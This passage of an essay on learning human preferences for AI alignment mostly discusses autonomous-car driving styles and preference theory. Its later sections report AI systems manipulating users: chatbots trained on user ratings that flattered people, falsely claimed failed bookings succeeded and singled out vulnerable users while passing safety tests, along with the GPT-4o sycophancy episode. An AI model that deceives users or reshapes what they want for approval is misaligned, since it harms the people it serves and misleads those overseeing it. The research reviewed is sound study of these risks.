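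Luck creates another problem if the system can affect what people see afterwards. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a system trained on partial observations learns to hide bad luck and to reveal good luck, even when revealing it has a downside, although the system has no control over the luck. A car trained this way might show the commuter the merges that went well and leave out the near misses.

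People also get used to things. Someone who lives with the cautious car for a month might come to like it because they have learned that arriving three minutes later rarely matters. Or they might have stopped noticing the delay, and would have become just as content with the other car. Their rating would rise in both cases, but it would reflect something they had learned about the consequences only in the first.

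### Separating ignorance from other explanations

To find out whether ignorance of the consequences explains the conflict, researchers would need to record people's driving and ratings, tell them the consequences, and record both again. Liang and colleagues compared ratings before and after people learned the facts, but had no demonstrations. Basu and colleagues had demonstrations, but nobody in their experiment experienced a driving style for more than a few minutes.

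A fuller experiment would first ask commuters to drive, rate rides with short and long gaps, and predict the consequences of each: how much time they would lose, how often other cars would cut in, how often drivers behind would brake, and how likely a crash would be. The researchers would then randomly assign commuters to three groups. One would see the consequences of a year of each style, with good and bad outcomes as common as they are in reality. Another would experience each style for a month. The third would get no new information, to show how much ratings and driving change on their own. Everyone would then rate the rides and drive again.

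Compared with the third group, the results might suggest the following for a commuter who originally drove with short gaps and endorsed long ones:

| What happens after the commuter learns more | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They now endorse short gaps | They had underestimated the cost of long gaps |
| They now drive with long gaps | They had underestimated the cost of short gaps |
| They endorse even longer gaps but drive as before | They had underestimated the risk, but something else keeps their driving the same |
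| Nothing changes, and their predictions were wrong | The consequences they misjudged don't matter much to them |
| Nothing changes, and their predictions were right | They already knew, so ignorance doesn't explain the conflict |

The predictions are needed to tell the last two rows apart, because a commuter who still endorses the cautious merge after seeing the queue may have known about it all along, or may not care about the drivers behind.

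Both informed groups are also necessary. A month is long enough for people to find out how annoying it is when other cars cut in, but too short to learn much about crashes. A simulation can show them the crashes, but they don't experience being late for work. In the group that lives with both styles, half should start with short gaps and half with long ones. If commuters learn from the experience, the two halves should tend to reach similar judgments. If they just get used to whatever they have, each half will tend to prefer the style it tried last.

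## Whether doing and judging answer the same question

The commuter's two answers could reflect the same values, with no vanity, ignorance or weakness of will involved. Only the driver knows when the car is about to brake, so the same person could prefer a short gap when driving and a long one as a passenger.

Suppose a short gap is worth 1 to the commuter because it saves time and keeps other cars from cutting in, while sudden braking costs them 1 for each unit of surprise. A short gap brings the driver half a unit of surprise and the passenger two units. A long gap is worth 0 in both seats, so the short gap compares as follows:

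Driver: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

Passenger: 1 − 2 = −1

The commuter weighs time against surprise the same way throughout. A learner whose reward function covers only the size of the gap must treat one of the two answers as an error. If the reward function also includes surprise, the learner can explain both answers and predict a third. If a display warned of braking and cut the passenger's surprise to 0.6 units, the short gap would be worth 0.4, so the commuter should accept it from the passenger seat too.

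### Control and the sense of risk

Horswill and McKenna (1999), in *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, used video simulations to measure the risks that 96 drivers were willing to take. Half imagined that they were driving the car and half that they were passengers. The imagined drivers chose speeds about 10 km/h faster than the filmed car, and the imagined passengers about 6 km/h faster. The groups differed significantly in speed, but not in following distance, overtaking or the gaps in traffic they would accept. So the best-known experiment on perceived control supports the claim that people want to go faster as drivers than as passengers, but gives little support to the commuter's two answers about gaps.

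Horswill and McKenna suggest that the result could come from an illusion of control, in which people accept more risk because they feel in charge. Participants in the experiment controlled nothing, so imagining the role was enough to change their answers. If drivers on real roads are overconfident in the same way, the passenger's answer is better and the conflict is real. But some of a driver's confidence is justified, because a driver who sees trouble ahead can slow down, while a passenger has to rely on the driver to notice it.

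The effect of losing control may also vary between people. Hammond and Horswill found in *The influence of desire for control on drivers' risk-taking behaviour* that drivers with a strong desire for control intended to drive faster and pull out into smaller gaps. The study compared drivers with each other, not with passengers, but it suggests that a single correction for being a passenger wouldn't suit everyone.

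Starkey and Charlton (2020), in *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, studied the question on real roads in New Zealand. Thirteen people drove a 180-kilometer route, ten rode along it while a research assistant drove, and fourteen watched video clips of it in a laboratory. At thirteen places, everyone rated how unsafe they felt or how risky the road seemed, on a scale from 1 to 10. Drivers gave the lowest ratings and viewers the highest. The difference between drivers and viewers was statistically significant (p = .021), but the difference between drivers and passengers was only marginally significant (p = .075).

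Ten passengers are too few to settle the matter, and the two groups in cars may not have rated the same driving. The assistant stayed at or below the speed limit, while the drivers chose their own speeds, and the researchers didn't record those speeds at the places people rated. A driver who had just slowed for a bend would have had good reason to feel safe.

The viewers' ratings give value learners more reason to be careful. Drivers and passengers rated narrow, winding roads as riskier than wide, straight ones, but the viewers rated the two about the same. The viewers also mentioned nearly twice as many features when explaining their ratings. Starkey and Charlton advise caution in generalizing from video. People who rate clips are in a third role, separate from driver and passenger, so a company that trains a car on their ratings learns what looks risky on a screen.

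### Demonstrating a wish, rating a ride and adjusting a car

If people's ordinary driving reflects their role as drivers, a researcher could instead ask them to demonstrate how they would like to be driven. Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics on Driving Style*, tried this with 42 Mercedes-Benz employees who didn't work on driver assistance. The employees drove out along a German motorway with no instructions on how to drive. On the way back, they drove as they would want an automated car to drive if they didn't have to watch the road.

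The researchers scored each drive from its top speed, its typical time gap to the car ahead, the share of time spent less than a second behind that car, and the share spent over the speed limit. A score near 0 means very defensive driving, and a score near 1 means very aggressive driving. The employees' own driving averaged 0.38 and the style they demonstrated averaged 0.36, not a significant difference (p = .27).

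A null result from 42 people does not rule out a small effect. A calculation from the reported figures puts the true average shift toward defensive driving at probably no more than about 0.06. Some individuals may still have shifted a lot in opposite directions, since those shifts would cancel out in the average.

The employees then rode the same route as passengers in a car that scored 0.18. They believed it could mostly drive itself, but a safety driver was using ordinary assistance systems and sometimes took over. On a scale from −3 to 3, the 23 people whose driving style was similar to the car's rated its comfort at 2.26 on average. The other 19, who all drove more aggressively than the car, rated its comfort at 1.83. The two groups found it about equally safe.

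This is weak evidence that people want a car to drive like them. Vasile and colleagues compared 2,544 individual ratings from the 42 people, so the difference looks more certain than it is. The correlation between people's comfort and how much the car's driving style differed from their own was also tiny, at .09. And since nobody rode in a car that drove more aggressively than they did, the defensive drivers may just have been easier to please.

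Afterwards, 26 of the 42 listed the car's style as one they would prefer for automated driving. At least three of them must have been in the group that drove more aggressively than the car. So people who had demonstrated a style of 0.36 when asked to show what they wanted were mostly willing to accept 0.18 once they had experienced it. However, they could select several styles, and they had just spent a whole trip in this one, which their employer had built.

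One explanation is that the employees were still driving when they demonstrated how they wished to be driven. They could imagine being passengers, but they still knew when they were about to brake. They seem to have been somewhat aware of the difference, since they said a co-driver would describe their driving as livelier than they would (2.90 against 2.62 on a five-point scale). Vasile and colleagues suggest that a car would have to drive more defensively than its owner to feel the same to the owner. That may be right, but people might also expect others to judge their driving more harshly wherever those others sat.

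Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let people adjust the car instead. Fourteen participants drove a simulated highway, then rode along it in automated mode and used a touchscreen to change settings such as when the car would start to overtake. They could feel each change right away. They settled on driving that was slower and smoother than their own, with larger gaps and a more central position in the lane.

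This result points the opposite way from the motorway demonstration, but it calls for caution. People couldn't change the lane position setting, so that difference probably came from the software. Some of the smoothness may have too, since software doesn't make the small, unneeded pedal movements that people do. Everyone drove manually first, so the order could have affected the results, and the researchers didn't test whether any of the differences were significant.

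Shah and colleagues also report that people's preferences were often "inversely related" to their own driving. This could happen even if the fastest drivers still wanted the fastest cars. Suppose everyone wants an automated car to leave a gap half a second longer than the one they leave themselves. The person who follows most closely as a driver would still want the shortest gap as a passenger, so the order wouldn't change. But if the researchers put all the drives on one common scale, nearly all the manual drives would fall on one side of the average and nearly all the automated ones on the other, and their measure would show an inverse relationship.

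In two other studies, passengers rated their own driving without knowing whose it was. Hajiseyedjavadi, Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation*, had 24 people drive through simulated British towns and countryside at the University of Leeds. They then rode through the same scenery with a replay of their own drive and with three computer controllers, pressing one button to approve and another to disapprove. The replay received the most approval, but its overall lead was significant only over the faster of two controllers modeled on human driving.

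In town, however, the slower controller drew about twice as many disapproving presses as the replay. It kept closer to the roadside, and people seem to have preferred how they had steered around parked cars themselves. Its lower speed evidently didn't make up for passing too close to things. The experiment included no other moving traffic, so we can't use it to draw conclusions about following distance.

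In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite on a simulated German country road. Ten participants dropped out with motion sickness. The remaining 32 rated the comfort of a gentle controller at 8.40 out of 10, a controller that kept to the middle of the lane at 7.92, a replay of their own steering at 7.06 and a sporty controller at 5.80. Software controlled the speed in every ride, including the recorded ones, so participants were judging only the steering.

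The comparison was also a little unfair to the participants. Haselberger and colleagues based the gentle controller on how people steer on real roads, but the replays came from a simulator. Half of the participants had never driven in one before, so the replayed steering, though their own, may have been clumsy.

| Study | What people did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Vasile and colleagues | Demonstrated how they would want to be driven | About the same as their own driving |
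| Vasile and colleagues | Rode in a defensive car and listed the styles they preferred | 26 of 42 included the car's style |
| Shah and colleagues | Adjusted an automated car during the ride | Slower and smoother than their own driving, with larger gaps |
| Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues | Rated a replay of their own drive and other controllers | Most approval for the replay, but a significant overall lead only over the fast controller |
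| Haselberger and colleagues | Rated a replay of their own steering and other controllers | Gentle steering more comfortable than their own |

These methods differ in what they let people express. People can demonstrate anything they are able to do with a car, but they are in control while they do it. They give ratings as passengers, but can only rate the rides on offer. When they adjust a car, they are still passengers but have some influence over what happens next, within the available settings. Being able to adjust the car may also change their judgment, because a passenger who can widen the gap at any moment has less to worry about than one who can't.

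The wording of a question can change people's answers even when they sit in the same seat for the same ride. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, Peng, Merat and colleagues had 24 people ride with the same three controllers on two separate days. Participants rated how comfortable the driving was on one day and how "natural" it was, meaning how close to their own driving, on the other. Overall, people found a defensive human style more comfortable than an aggressive one, especially on harder roads, but those who enjoyed risk and novelty rated the aggressive style as more natural. A value learner trained only on the naturalness ratings would give those people a car that drove like them, which might not be the car they found most comfortable.

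### Approving a rule and rejecting the case

A learner can also ask about driving in general or about one maneuver. Suppose the commuter ticks a box that says "never exceed the speed limit." The next day, the car stays behind a slow truck because passing it quickly would mean briefly going over the limit. The commuter approved of the rule but angrily rejects what it requires here.

Similarly, in the motorway study, the 16 people who didn't list the car's style among their preferences still rated its overall driving strategy at 3.94 out of 5. But when they commented on its choice of lane, they rated their comfort at −1.21. Many of these complaints came from people who wanted to change lanes, for example to go faster. Either figure would be misleading on its own, but the two are compatible, because people were largely free to choose which situations to rate and a car that drives well overall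 can still annoy its passengers briefly.

Neither level of judgment is always better. The general rule may fail because the commuter wasn't thinking about trucks when they ticked the box. The judgment in the moment may fail because they were impatient or wrong about the facts. Most of the motorway participants didn't know when German law allows a car to overtake on the right. The car overtook on the right only when that was legal, but the 16 people who preferred other styles rated the safety of these maneuvers at 0.45, compared with 2.60 among the 26.

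The learner could find out more by bringing the two judgments together when the commuter is calm. It might show them Monday's truck and ask whether they want to change the rule. If they add an exception for overtaking, the case has told the learner something that the rule left out. If they say "no, hold me to the limit, especially when I'm annoyed," the rule stands, and Monday's anger was a lapse by their own account. (The law limits which exceptions a car could accept, whatever the commuter says.)

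### When the question helps to create the preference

So far, we have assumed that the commuter has stable values that lead to different answers in different settings. More radically, people may often have no definite preference until someone asks, and the method of asking may partly determine the preference they form.

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets like these:

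- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the first bet when they had to pick one, but put a higher price on the second when they valued each separately. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern in 1973 among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino. A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the amounts of money when they name a price, and more to the chance of winning when they choose.

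In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argues that people often build their preferences as they answer, using whatever the task brings to mind. If that applies to the commuter, treating driving and ratings as two measurements of one preference is a mistake, because there may be no single preference for both to measure. Suppose the commuter picks the short gap whenever they drive and the long gap whenever they ride. With equal numbers of each choice and the same β for both, the usual method of fitting one reward function to both seats would make the commuter look indifferent, although they may care a good deal in either seat.

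But a preference can depend on the question without being arbitrary. Lichtenstein and Slovic chose bets that were nearly equal in value, so a small shift of attention could change which one a person preferred. Few people would prefer a car that crashes, however the question was asked. And the people in Morris and colleagues' study could report fairly accurately what had mattered in their choice of home, which would be surprising if people formed new preferences for every question. The question probably has the most effect when the options are close in value, as two safe and reasonably comfortable driving styles may well be.

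### Is there a rational self underneath?

Economists who accept that people behave inconsistently often try to work out the preferences a person would show if they made no errors. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticize this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts how the agent's preferences appear in behavior. They object that psychology gives no account of such an agent or of how it would form consistent preferences.

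One of their examples concerns a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit, whichever is displayed first. The customer need not have made any mistake in reasoning. Cake simply appeals to them more when they see it first. Many economists would still call this effect a bias and ask which food the customer truly prefers. But we have no grounds for assuming that the desires of an otherwise identical person who reasoned perfectly, with unlimited memory and attention, would be unaffected by the display.

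This seriously challenges any learner that treats inconsistency as proof of error. The commuter who wants short gaps in one seat and long gaps in the other may be like the cafeteria customer, and removing "bias" might not leave a single preferred gap. It also complicates the idea of a reflective preference, because the commuter might keep both preferences after informed and careful thought.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's criticism is weaker for other kinds of error. If someone tailgates because they overestimate the time it saves, we can call that a mistake without believing in a hidden agent. The same is true of a smoker who says that smoking is a mistake and asks for help. The standard comes from the facts in the first case and from the smoker in the second. The criticism applies to designers who supply the standard themselves by assuming that a rational person would be consistent.

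### Roles and values as the target

If preferences depend so much on the setting, perhaps a system shouldn't aim at them at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, and that a ranking of options loses much of that content. They propose that an AI system should meet the normative standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

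A good human chauffeur drives smoothly enough for someone to read in the back, obeys the law, and asks whether the passenger is in a hurry. They don't copy the employer's own driving or try to discover a single following distance that the employer truly prefers. Their driving also benefits the driver behind, whose wishes wouldn't appear in a record of the commuter's preferences.

The proposal shifts some of the difficulty to whoever writes the standards for a good chauffeur, who has to find out what passengers and other road users want, probably by watching and asking them. People also want different things from the same role, so the chauffeur still has to learn whether this passenger likes to arrive early or hates being thrown around. Role norms could protect people from a system that exploits their habits, but they could also let a manufacturer impose its own idea of good service. Zhi-Xuan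 and colleagues answer that the standards need the agreement of those affected, which is hard to get when millions of people share the roads.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which Zhi-Xuan co-wrote, calls for "thick" models of value. These would represent people's values and shared norms with more structure than a list of preferences or a reward function, partly so that a system can tell a lasting value from a passing wish. For the commuter, such a model might record that they want to be able to stop watching the road and don't want other drivers to suffer for their convenience. The car could use these values to work out a gap in heavy traffic, in rain or with a sleeping child in the back, where a stored figure of 1.5 seconds would be a poor guide.

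A thick model could explain why the commuter's two answers differ, and someone could check the explanation by asking the commuter. But the model would still need evidence, and wording can affect answers about values just as it affects answers about bets. The paper is largely a research agenda, and it covers institutions as much as individual systems. It doesn't show that a car with such a model would please its passengers more than a car with a well-placed dial for the gap.

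### Learning for the seat the person will be in

Whatever a learner is trying to infer, it can avoid some false conflicts by recording the role and setting in which each piece of evidence arose. In the Boltzmann choice model, this means replacing P(c | R) with P(c | R, z), where z describes whether the person was driving or riding, what they could see, how heavy the traffic was, and whether they could intervene. The reward for a gap may then depend on z. When the car chooses how to drive, it uses the z that will apply during the drive. In an autonomous car, the person will usually be a passenger.

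How the commuter drives may still help predict what they want as a passenger, so keeping the two completely separate would waste evidence. Suppose the commuter leaves a gap of 1 second when driving, and data from other people suggest that passengers want about 0.5 seconds more than they leave when they drive, give or take 0.4. The learner's first guess is 1.5 seconds. The commuter then sets the car to 1.2 seconds during a ride. The learner treats that setting as uncertain by 0.4 seconds too, so it weights the guess and the setting equally and arrives at 1.35 seconds. As the commuter makes more adjustments, their own driving affects the estimate less. Its effect should be small from the start if driving and passenger preferences are as weakly linked as the motorway study suggests.

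The setting should match actual use more closely than it did in these experiments. Vasile and colleagues' passengers concentrated on the traffic to rate it, and tried to imagine themselves in the driver's seat. The Leeds passengers watched the road and answered whenever they heard a beep. People who own an automated car will presumably answer emails or sleep. Someone who is reading may not notice a short gap, or may feel sick from braking that they would have tolerated while looking ahead. Weather also matters, since people on the country road felt less relaxed with the gentle controller in rain than in dry conditions, even though it steered the same way.

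A learner that explains every disagreement between the commuter's answers by adding a new circumstance will never find a mistake. It could decide that a smoker has one set of preferences before breakfast and another after dinner, and serve both. Being late is also a circumstance, but a commuter who tailgates only when late might still be ashamed of tailgating.

To separate a change of setting from a lapse, the learner can point out the difference between the person's two answers. A commuter who replies "of course, I can't see the braking coming when I'm not driving" is defending both answers. If they say "I should really drive like that myself," they are using one answer to criticize the other. Their explanation may be wrong, as Nisbett and Wilson would warn, so the learner should test it where it can. On a random selection of trips, it could warn passengers before the car brakes. If passengers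 accept shorter gaps on those trips, surprise explains at least part of the difference. If they don't, the commuter's explanation looks doubtful, and the learner should reconsider vanity, habit and ignorance.

The car's past behavior is also part of the setting. The motorway participants' trust in automated systems rose from 3.47 to 3.64 out of 5 after one ride, and Haselberger and colleagues expect that people who trust the technology more may become comfortable with more aggressive driving. The commuter may therefore want a shorter gap in their tenth week than in their first.

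## When the system can shape what people endorse

A commuter who wants a shorter gap in the tenth week than in the first may simply have learned to trust the car. But the car also determined what the commuter experienced during those ten weeks. A weak learner can do little more than read a person's approval, whereas a capable one can produce it:

- By flattery. The car compliments the commuter's good sense before asking for a rating. The rating goes up, although the commuter's view of gaps hasn't changed.
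- By selective presentation. The car reports every minute it saves and none of the near misses. What the commuter cares about stays the same, but their picture of the facts is wrong.
- By gradual change. The car trims the gap by a hundredth of a second each week. After a year or so, the commuter sincerely prefers a gap they would have refused on the first day.

Showing people the consequences before they rate, as in hindsight feedback, can correct a one-sided picture. It helps much less when preferences change gradually, because the commuter may know all the facts and still prefer the short gap. A system that always asks permission has the same weakness if it can influence the answer.

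In the earlier example with β = 2, one endorsement of the long gap favored long gaps by 7.4 to 1. Suppose the car proposes the long gap and can sometimes win approval whatever the commuter prefers:

| How often the car wins approval regardless | Approval if the commuter prefers long gaps | Approval if the commuter prefers short gaps | Odds for long gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 88% | 12% | 7.4 to 1 |
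| Half the time | 94% | 56% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 90% of the time | 99% | 91% | 1.1 to 1 |

Vanity similarly weakens an endorsement, though a learner might measure a person's vanity once and correct for it. But the car's persuasiveness may grow with training, so a correction that was right at first could later be too small.

A system can influence demonstrations too. If the car's menu offers only short gaps, the commuter will choose a short gap. After a year of riding that way, they may also follow more closely when they drive themselves. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that tools steer behavior by making some actions easy and others hard, and that recommender systems narrow what people choose without making them more satisfied. They also cite findings that making a choice can change what a person prefers, mostly when the initial preference was weak or uncertain.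 A system may therefore have the most influence over the preferences that a learner has the least evidence about.

### Whose preferences count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a formal description. Instead of one fixed reward function, they use a family of them, with a reward function R_θ for each state of mind θ that the person could be in. A state of mind includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each action *a* can change both the person's situation *s* and their state of mind, with probabilities given by:

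T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The person may now judge the same event differently before and after the change, so a designer has to decide which judgment counts.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially gives each showing −100. A single showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each further showing +100. The total for three showings depends on which Bob does the scoring:

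| Who judges | Total for three showings |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 |

A system that maximizes Bob's approval at each moment will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead, because his later approval outweighs his first objection.

Most of us would trust only the original Bob, since the conspiracy theories later damage his judgment. But suppose the system plays string quartets to a reluctant listener, who hates the first one and loves the rest. The numbers could be the same as in Bob's case, yet we would probably trust the listener at the end. Carroll and colleagues also note that the influence can seem desirable under a different story with the same mathematics. A learner therefore can't tell education from corruption from changes in approval alone.

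Always using a person's original preferences causes other problems. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him, and would try to restore his belief if he began to have doubts. Serving the original preferences can also change the person who held them. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then come to dislike the life. If the assistant still served his original preference, it would keep encouraging him.

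Kanwal and Tran observe that, in this framework, IRL favors the earlier preferences that people reveal in demonstrations, while RLHF favors their judgment after an interaction. If the commuter recorded their drives before buying the car and rated it a year later, the two may conflict because the car changed the commuter's preferences in between. The car can't have shaped the old drives, which is an advantage of learning from them, but the commuter may have had good reasons to change their mind since.

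Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't remove the problem. A system that looks only one step ahead won't convert Bob, because the first showing scores −100. But it will choose clickbait, which gains a click now and loses the user's trust later. Planning further ahead lets the system account for that loss, but it also makes slow forms of influence possible and worthwhile.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious one lets the system act only if every version of the person that it could bring about would judge the result at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, that leaves doing nothing as the only option. The examples are tiny and assume the system already knows how each version of the person would judge. Real systems wouldn't know this, which makes the problem harder. Carroll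 and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without having solved the problem.

### Judging by the person at the end

Kanwal and Tran accept that systems will change what people want, and try to say which changes are acceptable. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. In their proposal, the system tries to improve the person's estimated well-being under five constraints. The one closest to endorsement is "reflective endorsement," which limits how dissatisfied the person may be with the whole course of events, τ, when they look back with the preferences they have at the end, θ_T:

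D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Taken alone, this constraint lets a system comply by changing the person who judges it. Suppose the limit ε is 2, and the commuter's original self would have rated their dissatisfaction with short gaps at 5. The car can comply by leaving longer gaps, or by keeping the short gaps and getting the commuter used to them until their dissatisfaction falls to 1. If short gaps raise the car's estimate of the commuter's well-being, for instance by saving time, changing the commuter scores higher.

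The other four constraints block some of these plans:

- Bounded influence limits how far the system may move a person's preferences from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
- Epistemic integrity forbids the system from increasing the expected factual error in beliefs that shape preferences. It doesn't cover moral disagreement.
- Inner coherence limits the conflict between a person's wants, goals, commitments and values.
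- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

Epistemic integrity would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories are false, but it wouldn't protect the commuter who slowly gets used to short gaps, because getting used to them doesn't require believing anything false. Bounded influence would protect the commuter. If they would have wanted a 2-second gap under the baseline and now want 1.5 seconds, a limit of 0.3 seconds on the shift rules out the car's behavior, no matter how content they are.

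The details still need work. Kanwal and Tran describe part of this constraint as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline at each moment, so a sudden jump of 0.29 seconds would be allowed. They also limit the sum of these distances over time, so a small but lasting change, even a good one, can eventually reach the limit. A music service with minimal intervention as its baseline might have to stop just as its student was learning to love quartets. For educational systems, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline instead, which would allow more influence.

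Measuring inner coherence can reward the wrong change. A smoker who wants to quit has a craving that conflicts with a commitment. A system could reduce the measured disagreement by helping them quit or by persuading them to stop worrying about their health. In Kanwal and Tran's example, the lower-level goal changes to fit the higher commitment, but their formula doesn't require this.

So the proposal doesn't simply reward a system for changing the judge, but much of its protection depends on the baseline and the limits, which Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's current path involves serious harm, such as addiction. The paper is a theoretical sketch and reports no tests of the constraints.

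### Training a model on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a chatbot to get good ratings from its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

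The trained chatbots learned different tactics in different settings. They encouraged users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and agreed with users' political views, even extreme ones. When users were undecided about a harmful action that would put them in a good mood, the chatbots left out the drawbacks. When an attempt to book a trip failed, the chatbots either claimed success or suggested that the user might not want to go after all. That suggestion is a small version of Carroll and colleagues' problem, because the chatbots couldn't satisfy the user's wish and got a better rating by weakening it.

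In the therapy-style setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users easy to win over by harmful means. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored about the same as before training on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with people to please them).

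Attempts to prevent this worked only partly. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop the harmful behavior but made the chatbots look safer on standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting, the chatbot trained this way stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

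No real people took part in this experiment, and Williams and colleagues concede that their setup for undecided users was unrealistic. They trained on interactions of only one or two turns, and their attempts with up to ten were too unstable to show more. The results therefore support the claim that a chatbot can learn through training to find people whose approval is easy to win, but they don't show that it can change what someone wants over several months.

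### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with a real product when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of a user also seemed to make the problem worse in some cases. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

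Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and the results suggested that they liked it. Such trials measure ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns, so they cover behavior as well as approval. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. Checking endorsements against behavior may offer little protection here, because a chatbot that pleases people can do better on both measures. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

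### Ratings and regrets in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from December 12 to 19, 2025. It looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. Claude models classified the conversations so that researchers didn't have to read them.

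Severe cases of each kind appeared in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. The most common was severe potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076%. For a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software. They were more common among users who seemed vulnerable or dependent on the chatbot.

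To see how users rated such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

| What the classifier found | Thumbs-up rate compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgment or acted in a way at odds with their own values | Substantially lower |

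The ratings in the last row are low partly because the classifier often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret. For example, some people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say it hadn't sounded like them or that they should have trusted their own intuition. In the December sample, signs of such actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. Most people who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret and kept believing it, much as the converted Bob keeps approving.

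The researchers saw only what people said later in the same conversation, so they would have missed anyone who regretted following Claude's advice but didn't say so there. As Sharma and colleagues point out, the true rates are therefore probably higher.

A high rating for a potentially harmful conversation doesn't show that the harmful part caused it, because the ratings apply to whole conversations. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Many of them had also asked for what they got, and Sharma and colleagues accept that people may have a lasting wish to defer. The classifier is only roughly accurate. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but by that measure "moderate" and "severe" count as agreement. Anthropic was also studying its own product. It has acknowledged that AI companies often choose the questions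 in the studies they publish, and has let three outside institutions design and run studies on Claude usage data.

Disempowerment potential became more common among rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers can't say whether new models, different users or changes in who gives ratings caused this.

They also tested a preference model, which scores responses as a stand-in for human judgment during training. This one had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses did not much change the share of such replies. A preference model trained on more than raw user approval may therefore neither encourage disempowering replies nor reduce them.

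### Written rules for chatbots

Developers can also train models on written rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Sharma and colleagues note that training now often includes examples generated from such documents, though human feedback remains central.

The GPT-4o episode happened even though OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, as the company acknowledges. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the spec has an entire section on sycophancy, and that OpenAI had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when user trials look good.

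The two companies have also explained what they think a chatbot should do for people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes a default personality that is useful, supportive and respectful of different values, and admits that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects. Sharma and colleagues take more definite positions, though a research paper isn't company policy:

- On immediate requests, they count a direct answer as disempowering when a user hands a value judgment over to Claude. A better response might point the user back to their own values, ask for consent, or decline.
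- On long-term well-being, they warn that training on short-term preferences may not serve people's lasting interests. In an acute crisis, they put the user's safety ahead of their empowerment.
- On reliance, they see no harm in losing a skill unless the person needs it to understand the world or to act on their values. Someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no less empowered. Deferring to an AI isn't harmful in itself either.
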